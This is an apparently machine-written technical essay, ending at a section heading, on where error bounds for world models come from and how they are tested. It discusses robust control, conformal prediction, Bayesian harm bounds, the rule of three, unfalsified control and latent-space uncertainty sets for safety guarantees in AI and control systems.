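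Wenzel and colleagues sample the unknown function on finer and finer grids instead of using random functions. They calculate ‖s‖ for each grid and extrapolate to the value at which it levels off. The extrapolation is valid if the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the samples contain no noise, and the grids are already fine enough to show the long-run pattern. The required fineness depends on the function, so the grids could still miss a narrow spike between their points. The method suits cases where the unknown function is a slow computer program that engineers want to replace with a fast approximation, since they can safely run the program as often as they like.

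Most recent work assumes the error bound is known. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) takes the norm as known. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. It then assumes a known limit on the norm of the difference between a prior model and the true dynamics. The prior model and this limit are robust control's nominal model and error bound in different notation.

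Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, describe their smoothness assumptions as mild, but their algorithm also uses known norm bounds to set its safety margins. They advise users who don't know these bounds to overestimate them. Fiedler and colleagues had already objected to this advice because hardly anyone has a feel for the size of a norm, so users cannot tell whether a value is an overestimate.

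### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction requires no limit on slope, norm or error size. If 99 past errors of a model and one future error are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the future error is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it exceeds all the others is at most one in a hundred, so the largest past error is a limit with 99 per cent coverage.

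Exchangeability is the prior assumption here, and control systems often violate it. A new controller takes the plant into situations missing from the old data, and successive measurements resemble each other. In *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Chandra, Navneet and colleagues (2026) rely on a weaker condition to forecast city traffic. They assume that the dependence between two observations τ steps apart is at most Cρ^τ, with ρ below 1, so C and ρ take the place of the prior error bound. They also leave six hours between the calibration data and the test data, and adjust the forecast intervals as new errors arrive.

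Their theorem limits the long-run share of missed forecasts to the target rate plus small corrections, one of which shrinks as the time gap grows. The proof in the appendix derives a different correction, 2Cnρ/(1 − ρ), where n is the number of calibration points, but its last line omits this term. With C = 1, ρ = 0.5 and n = 100, the term equals 200, which is useless as a limit on a probability. On one of their data sets, recorded from Beijing taxis, the intervals contained 91.4 per cent of the outcomes, against a target of 90 per cent. This is good evidence of how the method performs on those data, but the proof does not show that it would perform as well on other traffic.

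### A bound taken from the model itself

The same paper offers a safety guarantee for a controller that sets traffic lights. A world model made of five neural networks predicts the next state of the traffic. A Lyapunov function gives each state a score, which should fall whenever queues or waiting times exceed their limits. The controller checks that the predicted score falls, so the proof must show that the real score falls too.

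The score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state. If the prediction's relative error is ε, the prediction misses the real next state by ε times the size of that state. The proof then limits the size of the real next state to (1 + J) times the size of the present one, where J measures how strongly real traffic amplifies a change. Formally, J is the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that relate the next state to the present one. The error in the score is therefore at most

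L × ε × (1 + J) × (size of the present state).

Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know J for real traffic, and they use the world model's Jacobian as a proxy. In the proof, they mark this step as approximate but treat it as exact from the next line on.

The result is sensitive to the substitution. With L = 2.41 and the model's J = 1.23, they calculate that the guarantee holds if ε is below 0.089, and they measured ε at 0.074. If the J of real traffic were above about 1.68, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall below 0.074 and the condition would fail. A J that high is plausible when traffic is near capacity, because a few extra cars can turn a moving queue into a blocked junction.

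The bound is circular at this step because the value 1.23 comes from a training technique that caps the network's weights regardless of how the traffic behaves. A model that is wrong because it is too smooth would therefore pass the test more easily than an accurate one. The measured error does come from outside the model, since Chandra and colleagues compared predictions with transitions they had held back from training. But this error is an average, and the proof uses it as a uniform bound. The derivation also divides the threshold by the average size of the state. The theorem omits this factor, and the omission is harmless only if the average size is at most 1.

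An engineer could repair the circular step without learning anything about the Jacobian. The proof uses J only to limit the size of the next state. Since a street holds a finite number of cars, the engineer could use a map to limit the queue lengths directly. As it stands, the evidence for the controller is empirical. On a simulated grid of 16 junctions, 95 per cent of its episodes had no violation, compared with 69 per cent for a standard learning method.

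### The Bayesian alternative

Bengio and colleagues' pessimistic harm estimate, from the previous section, uses no hard error bound. Their oracle starts with a collection of theories about the world, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Its estimate is high enough as long as the true theory is among those it still classifies as plausible.

The theorem therefore has to show that the true theory remains plausible. Let π be its prior probability and pₜ its probability after t observations. When the data come from that theory, the expected next value of 1/pₜ is at most its current value. A positive quantity with this property that starts at 1/π will ever reach 1/(δπ) with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability always stays above δπ. In the simplest version of the safeguard, the oracle keeps every theory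 whose probability is above that threshold. If π is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the threshold is one in a hundred million.

This argument has considerable advantages over the other methods. It requires no limit on a slope or a norm, and the data need not be exchangeable, so the agent can choose its actions based on earlier results. The agent also becomes less cautious as observations rule out theories.

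The prior knowledge is now in π, which must be above zero, and the designer needs a positive lower limit on it to choose the threshold. Suppose the oracle for the carriage considers delays of 0, 0.05 and 0.1 s, but the real delay is 0.2 s. As noisy timings accumulate, the probability concentrates on 0.1 s, the nearest theory. Under that theory a gain of 10 is stable, so the calculated risk approaches zero even though the real carriage's swings would grow without limit. Credal sets, which replace the single prior with a set of distributions, are one attempt to relax this requirement.

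The opposite failure is excessive caution. A theory can match the truth on everything observed so far but predict disaster for one untried action. Those observations can't make it less probable relative to the true theory, just as readings from two thermometers can't rule out a hot spot between them. Only a low prior probability can keep such a theory from making the system too cautious, and the designer has to assign that prior in advance.

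The theorem also concerns exact probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues note that exact Bayesian induction usually requires too much computation. They suggest approximating the probabilities with neural networks that become more accurate with more training, and estimating the remaining error by sampling. A guarantee that uses such an approximation also needs a bound on that error.

### Sources for the six levels of world model

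Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model from W0 to W5 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The first two columns of the table below summarise their scale. The other two relate the methods discussed above to that scale and are not part of their proposal.

| Level | World model | Possible source of an error bound | What someone has to know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
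| W0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | None, because there is no explicit prediction to check | Not applicable |
| W1 | A trained black-box simulator | Errors on held-out data, or a norm bound | That future cases are exchangeable with past ones, or the norm |
| W2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that humans have made | The Bayesian harm bound | That the true model has a prior probability above zero |
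| W3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts' ranges for each mechanism | That the list of mechanisms is complete |
| W4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | The proof, plus measured starting conditions | That the physical theory holds here, and how far the measurements may be off |
| W5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | No bound needed | Nothing about the world |

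The test at W2 checks whether the learned distribution gives enough weight to models such as those in the scientific literature. This is useful evidence about the prior, but only for theories somebody has already written down. W3 resembles the carriage's parts list, and could also be missing an item.

At W4, a sound abstraction is a model that contains a matching step for every step the real dynamics can take. If the proof succeeds, coverage follows from physics, which is an ideal source for the error bound. However, the computation would be immense, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physical law alone does not determine. Those facts have to come from data, and drawing conclusions from data requires assumptions.

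They also expect hand-built models, such as those for aircraft controllers, to reach W4 or W5. That seems generous as a general rule, because engineers built the rigid model of the beam and the delay-free model of the carriage by hand, and both models left out the behaviour that made the loop unstable.

W5 avoids the problem by giving up claims about outcomes. A W5 guarantee must hold in every possible world, so it can cap the speed a controller commands at 2 metres per second but can't rule out the carriage hitting someone. Most useful guarantees concern outcomes, so a real system would have to mix levels, as Dalrymple and colleagues allow, with strict models for its engineered parts and looser ones for people. A hospital might have a W4 model of an infusion pump and a W1 model of the staff who set the dose, and the error bound for the patient's safety would have to cover both.

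## Testing the error bound against data

Measurements cannot establish an error bound on their own, but they can show that one is wrong. If the data sheet for the motor drive specifies 40 ms and an oscilloscope shows 70 ms, the data sheet is wrong.

### Could the model have produced these data?

Smith and Doyle turned this comparison into a formal test in 1992. The engineer starts with a nominal model, a limit on the modelling error, a limit on the noise, and the record of an experiment with known input and measured output. The engineer then checks whether some permitted modelling error, combined with some permitted noise, would produce exactly the recorded output. If no such pair exists, the data invalidate the model; otherwise, the model is consistent with this experiment.

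Suppose the carriage with T = 0.1 s has a position sensor accurate to 0.5 cm. The engineer commands a sinusoidal speed at 5 radians per second, with an amplitude for which the nominal model predicts position swings of 10 cm to either side. At this frequency, the bound ωT permits a relative error of 0.5, or 5 cm. If the real delay is 0.2 s, the measured wave differs from the predicted one by up to 9.6 cm. Even the largest permitted modelling error would leave 4.6 cm to attribute to sensor noise, about nine times the sensor's limit, so the experiment invalidates the model.

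The engineer repeats the test at 0.2 radians per second, again with swings of 10 cm. The difference is only 0.4 cm. The bound permits 0.2 cm of that and noise can explain the rest, so the carriage passes the test even though the bound is false.

For realistic models, Smith and Doyle keep the modelling error within its limit, calculate the least noise that would account for the data at each frequency, and add up the energy of that noise. If the total exceeds the noise limit, the model is invalid. A total below the limit is less conclusive, because the modelling errors found separately at each frequency may not combine into one system that responds only after its input arrives. Smith (1990), in *Model Validation for Uncertain Systems*, had already applied this approach to a laboratory process-control experiment.

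The test requires no assumptions about the physical plant. Assumptions such as linearity belong to the model, so a "no" is valid for any plant. But after a "yes", the modelling error and noise that explain the data need not resemble the real ones, and the next experiment may still invalidate the model. *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation* (Smith and Dullerud, 2002) says that experiments leave a model "only invalidated or not invalidated", and adds that the test yields a lower bound on the mismatch between model and plant. The fast carriage test, for example, shows that T must be at least 0.18 s. The designer needs an upper bound, which no number of such tests can supply.

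### Noise or modelling error

The slow test left a residual, or unexplained difference, of 0.4 cm. Sensor noise could account for all of it, in which case the carriage may have no delay. Or the sensor may have been perfect and the delay may be 0.2 s. The record fits both explanations, but with a gain of 10 the carriage settles if there is no delay and becomes unstable if the delay is 0.2 s.

Smith and Doyle point out that an engineer can generally attribute residuals entirely to noise or entirely to modelling error. They therefore call the choice of bounds a "poorly posed problem", and knew of no systematic theory for choosing them. The choice matters because noise is added to the signals, so a model whose only uncertainty is noise cannot account for instability that the nominal model does not predict. The popular identification methods of the time attributed all residuals to noise. Attributing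 them all to modelling error is safer for stability but makes the controller slower than necessary.

Engineers run many experiments to separate modelling error from sensor error. If the carriage swings 1 m to either side in the slow test, the difference due to the delay grows to 4 cm while the sensor's error stays at 0.5 cm. The bound permits only 2 cm of modelling error, so this version of the test does invalidate the model. But the engineer has to know that the sensor's error does not grow with the swing.

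World models have the same ambiguity, often without the remedy of repeating the test with a larger input. If a hospital's model gives a patient a 2 per cent chance of deteriorating and the patient deteriorates, the model may be wrong, or the patient may be one of the 2 per cent. The hospital can't rerun the same patient to find out which. A single outcome can contradict a model only if the model ruled it out, so no single outcome can contradict a model that gives every outcome some probability.

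### How many clean trials an error rate needs

Repeated trials can put an upper bound on how often a model is wrong. Suppose the model errs with probability p in each of N independent trials. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. N trials without an error therefore support an error rate below about 3/N at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug researchers use it to bound the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

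| Error rate to exclude | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

The last row is the ε that a 1,000-step run needs for a 99 per cent chance of no model errors. Existing tests of AI systems are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model gave no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the result would support a harmful-answer rate below 0.57 per cent. A model that answers harmfully once in a thousand prompts would pass a test of that size 59 per cent of the time.

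None of the carriage designer's 5,000 timings exceeded 0.06 s. If the timings are independent, they support a rate of late commands below 0.06 per cent. At ten commands a second, that would allow almost 190,000 late commands a year. To keep the chance of a late command in a year below 1 per cent, the designer would need about 300 years of operation without one. Any system with a constant error rate needs error-free trials about 300 times as long as the period over which the chance of an error must stay below 1 per cent. The figure d = 0.01 in the template must therefore come mainly from the parts list.

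Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by Bayesian reasoning. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it a one-half probability of running another t hours without failure. Justifying even odds that it will run for a billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. If the target is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the assessor essentially has to believe before the test starts that the program will meet the target.

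Testing the parts separately does not necessarily help. Suppose a system fails only when both of its components fail, and each has passed 1,000 trials. Multiplying the two limits of 0.003 gives a limit of about one in a hundred thousand for the system, but this is valid only if the components fail independently. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), testing the components has no advantage over testing the whole system when no assumption is made about how the failures depend on each other.

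Fast simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective, accepts this but notes that the doubt then moves to the test equipment and the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. If that procedure catches only half of the errors, the limit doubles to 6/N. Testing a world model adds another difficulty, because a simulator that shares the model's assumptions will confirm the model's predictions even where both are wrong.

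### When the conditions change

The rule of three requires independent trials drawn from the conditions of use. A developer who runs a world model for 300 episodes of 1,000 steps has 300,000 predictions, but if each episode covers one patient or one stretch of road, errors will cluster within episodes. In the extreme case, where each episode is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the developer has only 300 independent trials and can claim an error rate of at most 1 per cent.

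A change in conditions multiplies the limit by c, the mismatch ratio in Ross and Bagnell's bound, raising it from 3/N to 3c/N. When c = 100, a record of 300,000 clean trials limits the error rate only to 0.001. If use includes a situation that never appeared in the trials, c is infinite and the record gives no limit. The carriage designer's timings were taken with no other traffic on the control network, so they give no limit for a busy one.

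Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could use test results from one environment to calculate a program's reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the relevant differences between the two. At least as many differences matter for a learned world model, and the AI system's own actions can create new ones.

Changing the model also changes the conditions of the test. Software engineers who repair a fault may introduce a worse one, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that confidence in a repair requires another long period without failure. If a developer retrains a world model every week, earlier trials without failure count towards the new version only if the developer can show that retraining did not make any predictions worse.

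The number of uses matters even when conditions stay the same. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried. An error rate of 0.00001 would produce about 10,000 errors in a billion queries.

More recent statistical methods rely on the same premise. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop testing a system that sometimes fails. Testers track an upper bound on the chance that the next input will produce a failure they have not seen before, and stop when that bound is low enough. In its basic form, the rule assumes that all inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

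### Unfalsified control

Michael Safonov, who co-wrote the history of LQG's failures, proposed a way to avoid the prior error bound. He argued that because data can only refute, engineers should use them to refute controllers directly and assume nothing about the plant. He and T. C. Tsao set out this method, called unfalsified control, in 1997. It is meant to remove a danger that Safonov (2016) explains in *Robust control*. A controller that adapts using wrong assumptions may keep choosing unstable settings even when any observer could see the instability.

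The designer supplies a set of candidate controllers and a performance requirement. While one candidate runs, a computer records the commands u and the outputs y. For every other candidate, it calculates the target that would have made that candidate issue the same commands. Safonov calls this a fictitious reference signal. For the carriage, u = k(r − y), so the fictitious target is y + u/k. If the carriage is at 0.5 m and the command is 1 m/s, the fictitious target is 0.6 m for a gain of 10 and 1.0 m for a gain of 2. The record therefore tests both gains, although only one was connected. If the record violates the performance requirement for a candidate's fictitious target, the data falsify that candidate.

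An early application was tuning PID controllers, the most common type in industry. These respond to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, with a separate gain for each. Five values of one gain, three of another and two of the third make 30 candidate controllers. Trial and error would test them one at a time, whereas a single record can eliminate many of them before they run.

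Jun and Safonov (2002), in *Controller Parameter Adaptation Algorithm Using Unfalsified Control Theory and Gradient Method*, restate the 1997 theorem on when a candidate survives. A candidate is unfalsified if and only if, for every target consistent with both the record and the candidate's equation, at least one full history of commands and outputs agrees with the record, obeys the equation and meets the requirement. The theorem contains no model of the plant, and Jun and Safonov accept that the method cannot support claims about the plant's future behaviour without further assumptions.

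*Stability of Unfalsified Adaptive Control Using Multiple Controllers* (Wang and Safonov, 2005) does prove a claim about future behaviour. Its algorithm gives each candidate controller a cost based on its worst performance so far, and switches when another candidate's cost is lower by a set margin. If there are finitely many candidates and at least one is stabilising, the switching eventually stops and the system is stable. The theorem restricts the form of the controllers and the cost, and for simplicity it sets noise, disturbances and initial conditions to zero, but it does not restrict the plant.

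The method still assumes that some candidate works. Jun and Safonov acknowledge that there is no systematic way to choose the set, and that the data may falsify every member of a small one. If the carriage's delay is 0.2 s, only gains below about 7.9 are stable, so a set of 10, 20 and 40 contains no solution. To know that a set contains a solution, the designer needs an upper limit on the delay, which T provided.

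Still, this assumption can be much weaker than the one it replaces. If the designer includes a gain of 0.1, the set contains a working controller for any constant delay below 15.7 s. A robust design with T = 15 s would have to run permanently at a gain below 0.07. Unfalsified control can keep the low gain in reserve and use a higher one if the data allow it, so a very loose prior bound no longer means that the carriage has to move very slowly.

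### Learning by failure

The drawback is that the algorithm may connect a controller that does not work. *Unfalsified Adaptive Control* (Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon, 2007) demonstrates this with a plant that is unstable unless the controller's gain is above 1. The algorithm can choose between a good controller with a gain of 2 and a bad one with a gain of 0.5. The test starts with the good controller and allows a switch every five seconds. The algorithm switches to the bad controller, and how long it takes to switch back depends on the plant's initial state.

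| Initial state | Time with the bad controller | Largest control signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 s | 4.05 |
| 2 | 10 s | 54.65 |
| 10 | 20 s | 7,483 |
| 120 | 35 s | 1,228,000 |

Dehghani and colleagues do not describe this as instability, because the algorithm returns to the good controller each time. But they show that no fixed limit on the time with a bad controller holds for all initial states. They also explain why a bad candidate's instability may not be visible in the recorded data until the algorithm connects it. The algorithm compares candidates on the same commands and outputs but with different fictitious targets, and while a good controller keeps the signals small, a bad candidate's cost can stay small too. Dehghani and colleagues add that other adaptive methods may do no better if they also assume nothing about the plant.

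Learning in this way is acceptable when failures do little harm. For example, a designer can try a bad gain on a carriage with a buffer at the end of its rail, or in simulation. Where a single failure would be catastrophic, a guarantee that the system eventually settles is no use, since the catastrophe may come first. The designer would need a limit on the harm during each trial, and that requires prior knowledge of the plant.

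Running trials for the rule of three carries a similar risk. If the system is worse than its developer hopes, it will fail in some of the 300,000 trials. When failures are catastrophic, the developer has to run the trials somewhere harmless, such as a simulator or an isolated test site, where conditions differ from those in use. The developer then needs a separate argument that the difference does not matter.

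### Reviewing a record of good predictions

Suppose a developer reports that a world model made 10,000 predictions and every outcome fell within the range the model allowed. A reviewer can conclude that these data do not invalidate the model. The wider the ranges were, the weaker this evidence for the model is, because a model that allows every outcome will always have a perfect record. If the ranges were wide enough to include an accident, the record is not evidence that accidents are rare.

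The reviewer can also put an upper limit on the error rate if the trials were independent, came from the conditions of use with the deployed policy in control, and all tested the current version of the model. Ten thousand clean trials then support a rate below 0.0003 at 95 per cent confidence. Over a run of 1,000 steps, nε is 0.3, so even with a correct proof about the model, the chance of harm could be up to 30 per cent. This figure covers only outcomes outside the model's ranges. If the model predicts probabilities, the reviewer also needs evidence that those probabilities are accurate, which a count of clean trials does not provide.

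Published counts often can't be used in this calculation without adjustment. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report results at or near zero. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted tasks and attempted each one 30 times. A thousand runs of one task can bound the error rate on that task but not on others. The reviewer also needs to know how thoroughly the developer looked for errors, a question that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking about drug trials that report no harm.

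Tests that try to break the model, like the fast sine wave for the carriage, are the most likely to expose a false bound. They do not give an error rate, because they are not a sample of ordinary use. A representative sample gives a rate but may never include the worst conditions. A reviewer should ask for both kinds of test and count their trials separately.

If the safety argument requires an error rate of 0.00001, the developer needs 30 times as many trials as the 10,000 already run. The developer can run 290,000 more, or justify the difference with knowledge from outside the trials, such as a physical limit or a list of parts.

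## Checking whether the model has too many dimensions to bound

The carriage's error bound limits one unknown number, the delay. A world model of a hospital may have thousands of variables. Each additional variable makes it harder to obtain an error bound, to compute the worst case that the bound allows, and to find a controller that is safe in that worst case. A developer should check separately whether each task can be done, because success at one does not imply success at the next.

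### How many samples a bound needs

Suppose a model's error f depends on d variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The engineer already knows that f has a slope limit of 1, meaning that f never changes by more than the largest change in any single variable. To know f to within 0.05 everywhere, the engineer needs every point to be within 0.05 of a sample in every variable. Each sample covers a d-dimensional cube with sides of 0.1, so the engineer needs 10 samples for one variable, 100 for two and 10ᵈ for d. No arrangement needs fewer, because each cube fills only 1/10ᵈ of the total volume.

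| Variables | Samples | Time at a million samples per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | A thousandth of a second |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 second |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | Almost 3 hours |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | About 3 million years |

This count applies to a bound that holds everywhere. The rule of three does not depend on d, so 3,000 clean trials support an error rate below 0.001 for a model of any size. But the number of variables still affects c, the mismatch ratio between use and trials. If a policy doubles how often each of 20 independent variables is high, all 20 are high together 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often.

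Knowing the system's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If f is a sum of 20 functions of one variable each, ten samples along each axis, or 200 in all, are enough. But these samples cannot establish that f has this form, because an error that appears only when two variables are both high would not affect any of them.

### Computing the worst case

An engineer who has a bound must still find the worst system it allows. A plant usually has several separate errors, for example in the motor, the sensor and the load. Treating them as one large error would allow impossible combinations, such as a load that distorts the sensor's readings, so robust control treats them separately, using the structured singular value, μ. Let the matrix M describe how the nominal loop carries the effect of each error back to its source, and let Δ be a matrix with one block for each error. Then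 1/μ is the size of the smallest Δ of this form for which I − MΔ has no inverse, which puts the loop on the edge of instability.

In *Computational complexity of μ calculation* (1993), Braatz, Young, Doyle and Morari proved that computing μ is NP-hard when some or all of the errors are unknown real numbers, such as masses. A fast method for an NP-hard problem, meaning one whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size, would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. They concluded that looking for exact methods is probably futile except for small problems. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) draws the same conclusion.

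World models more often resemble a Markov decision process, in which a system moves between states with probabilities that depend on the chosen action. A robust version replaces these probabilities with a set of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that finding the worst case for even one fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof starts from the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether a round trip on a map of one-way roads can visit every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state, and the uncertainty set contains all transition probabilities along the roads for which the probabilities of entering each town also add up to 1. The only reward is for being in the starting town, so the worst case stays away longest, and its value shows whether the round trip exists. *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*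 (2021) cites a proof that, unless P = NP, no fast method can even approximate the answer to within a chosen error for every such problem.

The hardness results above matter only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved or refuted. They do not depend on the exponential time hypothesis, the claim that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, describes hypotheses of this kind as stronger conjectures than P ≠ NP, so refuting one would not affect the hardness results. It would only remove a reason to expect that hard cases must take exponential time. The practical gain may be small, since an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis, and for n = 10,000 that is about 10³⁰ steps.

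Engineers avoid exact computation in two ways. One is to choose a rectangular uncertainty set, which lets the worst case differ freely from state to state, so a computer can work backwards one state at a time. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), rectangular sets are the only ones that permit this in general. But they make the analysis more conservative. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind, taking 60 minutes against the wind and 40 minutes with it. The trip takes 100 minutes whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular set allows a headwind in both directions, which would make the trip 120 minutes, so a drone with a 110-minute battery would fail the check.

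The other way is to compute limits on μ, as the control toolbox *dkpy* (2025) does. If μ lies between 1 and 1.25, the loop is stable for every error smaller than 0.8, and some error of size 1 destabilises it. Errors between 0.8 and 1 remain undecided, but proving stability requires only the upper limit on μ. On benchmark problems collected by the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, the best algorithms gave very accurate results very quickly. NP-hardness concerns the worst problems of each size, and many real plants pose easier ones. For large problems, though, Young and Doyle found in *Properties of the mixed μ problem and its bounds* (1996) that existing techniques guaranteed easy computation only when μ equals its upper limit.

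In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme at ARIA, Ammann accepts that direct proofs may be intractable for a neural network that controls a power grid. The plan instead proposes neural certificates. An AI system searches for a function whose existence implies safety, and a small trusted program checks the function, which takes far less work than finding it. This is a promising way to reduce the computation needed, but the certificate applies only to the modelled grid.

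### When a wider set leaves no safe controller

A designer who is unsure of a bound can enlarge it. This only makes the carriage slower, because a low enough gain is safe for any delay. The result is different for a plant that drifts away from its target when uncontrolled, such as P(s) = 1/(s − a) with a = 5. A small deviation in this plant grows as e^(5t), or about 150-fold in one second.

With a proportional gain k, the nominal loop has H(s) = k/(s + k − a), which is stable only if k is above a. The error bound for delays up to T is again ωT, so the small-gain test requires

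kT × ω/√(ω² + (k − a)²) < 1 for every ω.

The fraction approaches 1 at high frequencies, so the test certifies gains up to 1/T, as it did for the carriage. Here the gain also has a lower limit, which can meet the upper one. The last column gives the exact range for comparison.

| Assumed T | Gains the test certifies | Gains that are stable for every delay up to T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | Above 5, up to 20 | Above 5, below about 28 |
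| 0.10 s | Above 5, up to 10 | Above 5, below about 12.7 |
| 0.15 s | Above 5, up to 6.7 | Above 5, below about 7.5 |
| 0.20 s | None | None |

Widening the uncertainty set is cautious only where doing little is safe. If the real delay is at most 0.1 s, a gain of 8 works. A designer who doubles the delay bound T to be careful has no certified controller, and switching the controller off lets the deviation grow.

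Models with many parts can easily have this problem, because worst cases add up. Suppose the delay comes from 40 parts, each of which adds between 0 and 5 ms. The worst total is 0.2 s, which rules out every gain. If the 40 delays are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, the total averages 0.1 s and exceeds 0.13 s in fewer than one machine in a thousand. With T = 0.13 s, the test certifies gains up to 7.7. Assuming independence gives the designer a usable controller, but the written guarantee must then include that assumption and the probability that the delay exceeds 0.13 s.

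The same applies to an AI system that recommends drug doses. If the set of patient models is wide enough, every dose might be dangerous under at least one model. A safeguard that rejects every dose leaves the patient untreated, which may be the most dangerous choice for a severe infection. Before widening a set of models, a developer should therefore ask what the fallback would do and how long it would remain safe.

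### What a distance means in a latent space

In many learned world models, an encoder compresses camera images into a latent state, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and the model predicts the next list rather than physical quantities. The list has far fewer dimensions than the images, which seems to help, but an error bound on it limits only the distance between lists, and the safety claim is about eggs, cars or patients.

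Latent distance has no physical unit. A developer could multiply every latent number by 10 and adjust the rest of the network to keep its predictions the same, and every latent distance would grow tenfold. To convert a latent distance into centimetres, the developer needs another slope limit, on how fast the physical situation can change as the latent state changes.

Sometimes no such limit exists. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that a latent state may compress hazard information or merge situations with different hazards. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. If the encoder gives an oily spatula and a dry one the same latent state, the distance between them in latent space is zero, so no error bound in that space can distinguish them.

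In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) tried to build a useful uncertainty set despite these difficulties. They replace ordinary distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and does not change when a developer rescales the latent numbers. Their set contains every prediction within a certain divergence of the model's own, except those that put too much probability on latent states unlike the ones in the training data.

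They choose the radius by conformal prediction. For each recorded run, they take the largest divergence between what the model predicted and what the encoder then produced, and set the radius so that most runs stay within it. Because each run counts as one case, the failure probability applies to the whole run and does not add up over its steps. A second network then searches the set for the worst prediction, while the robot's safety policy learns to withstand it.

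They first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle, using a world model trained on 4,000 runs. The car's steering sometimes reversed in one version, and its position drifted in the other. Because they knew the true equations, they could calculate which states were really safe.

| Uncertainty set | Reversed steering: safe states rejected | Reversed steering: unsafe states accepted | Drift: safe states rejected | Drift: unsafe states accepted |
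|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Half the radius | 1.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Twice the radius | 12.6% | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary distance | 79.0% | 0% | 0.1% | 25.0% |
| Unfamiliar states allowed | 38.1% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0% |

In the row for ordinary distance, the set was far too wide for one disturbance and too narrow for the other, even though Seo and Bajcsy calibrated it in the same way as the full method. The full method did much better. In the drift version, 2.1 per cent of its test runs ended in failure, compared with 21.8 per cent for a safety filter that relied on the model's average prediction. But it still accepted 6.6 per cent of unsafe states, despite being calibrated for a 1 per cent error rate, because the calibration limits how often the encoded observations leave the set, not how often the filter misclassifies states.

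In a simulated task, a robot arm had to slide one block onto another without dropping it, with unknown friction and mass. With one control policy, the method cut failures from 54 to 19 per cent and raised successes from 44 to 73 per cent. When unfamiliar states were allowed, the arm never succeeded and still failed in 43 per cent of runs. With a second policy, allowing unfamiliar states reduced failures to 11 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the full method, but the arm again never succeeded.

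Finally, they had a real robot arm slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, and varied the friction by covering the spatula with different tapes. The safety filter reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent. In a separate test, with 20 trials per method, the robot used the world model to choose among eight candidate actions, and its success rate rose from 35 to 70 per cent, or from 7 successes to 14. This is encouraging, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two rates overlap.

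Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge several limitations. The search may miss the worst prediction, and it can go outside the set because the set's limits are only penalties. Coverage may also weaken as the search moves away from the calibration data, and the method cannot find outcomes that the world model never learned to represent. The experiments support the method as a way to make robots more reliable, but they do not establish the bound on physical error that a guarantee would need.

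### Contracts between modules

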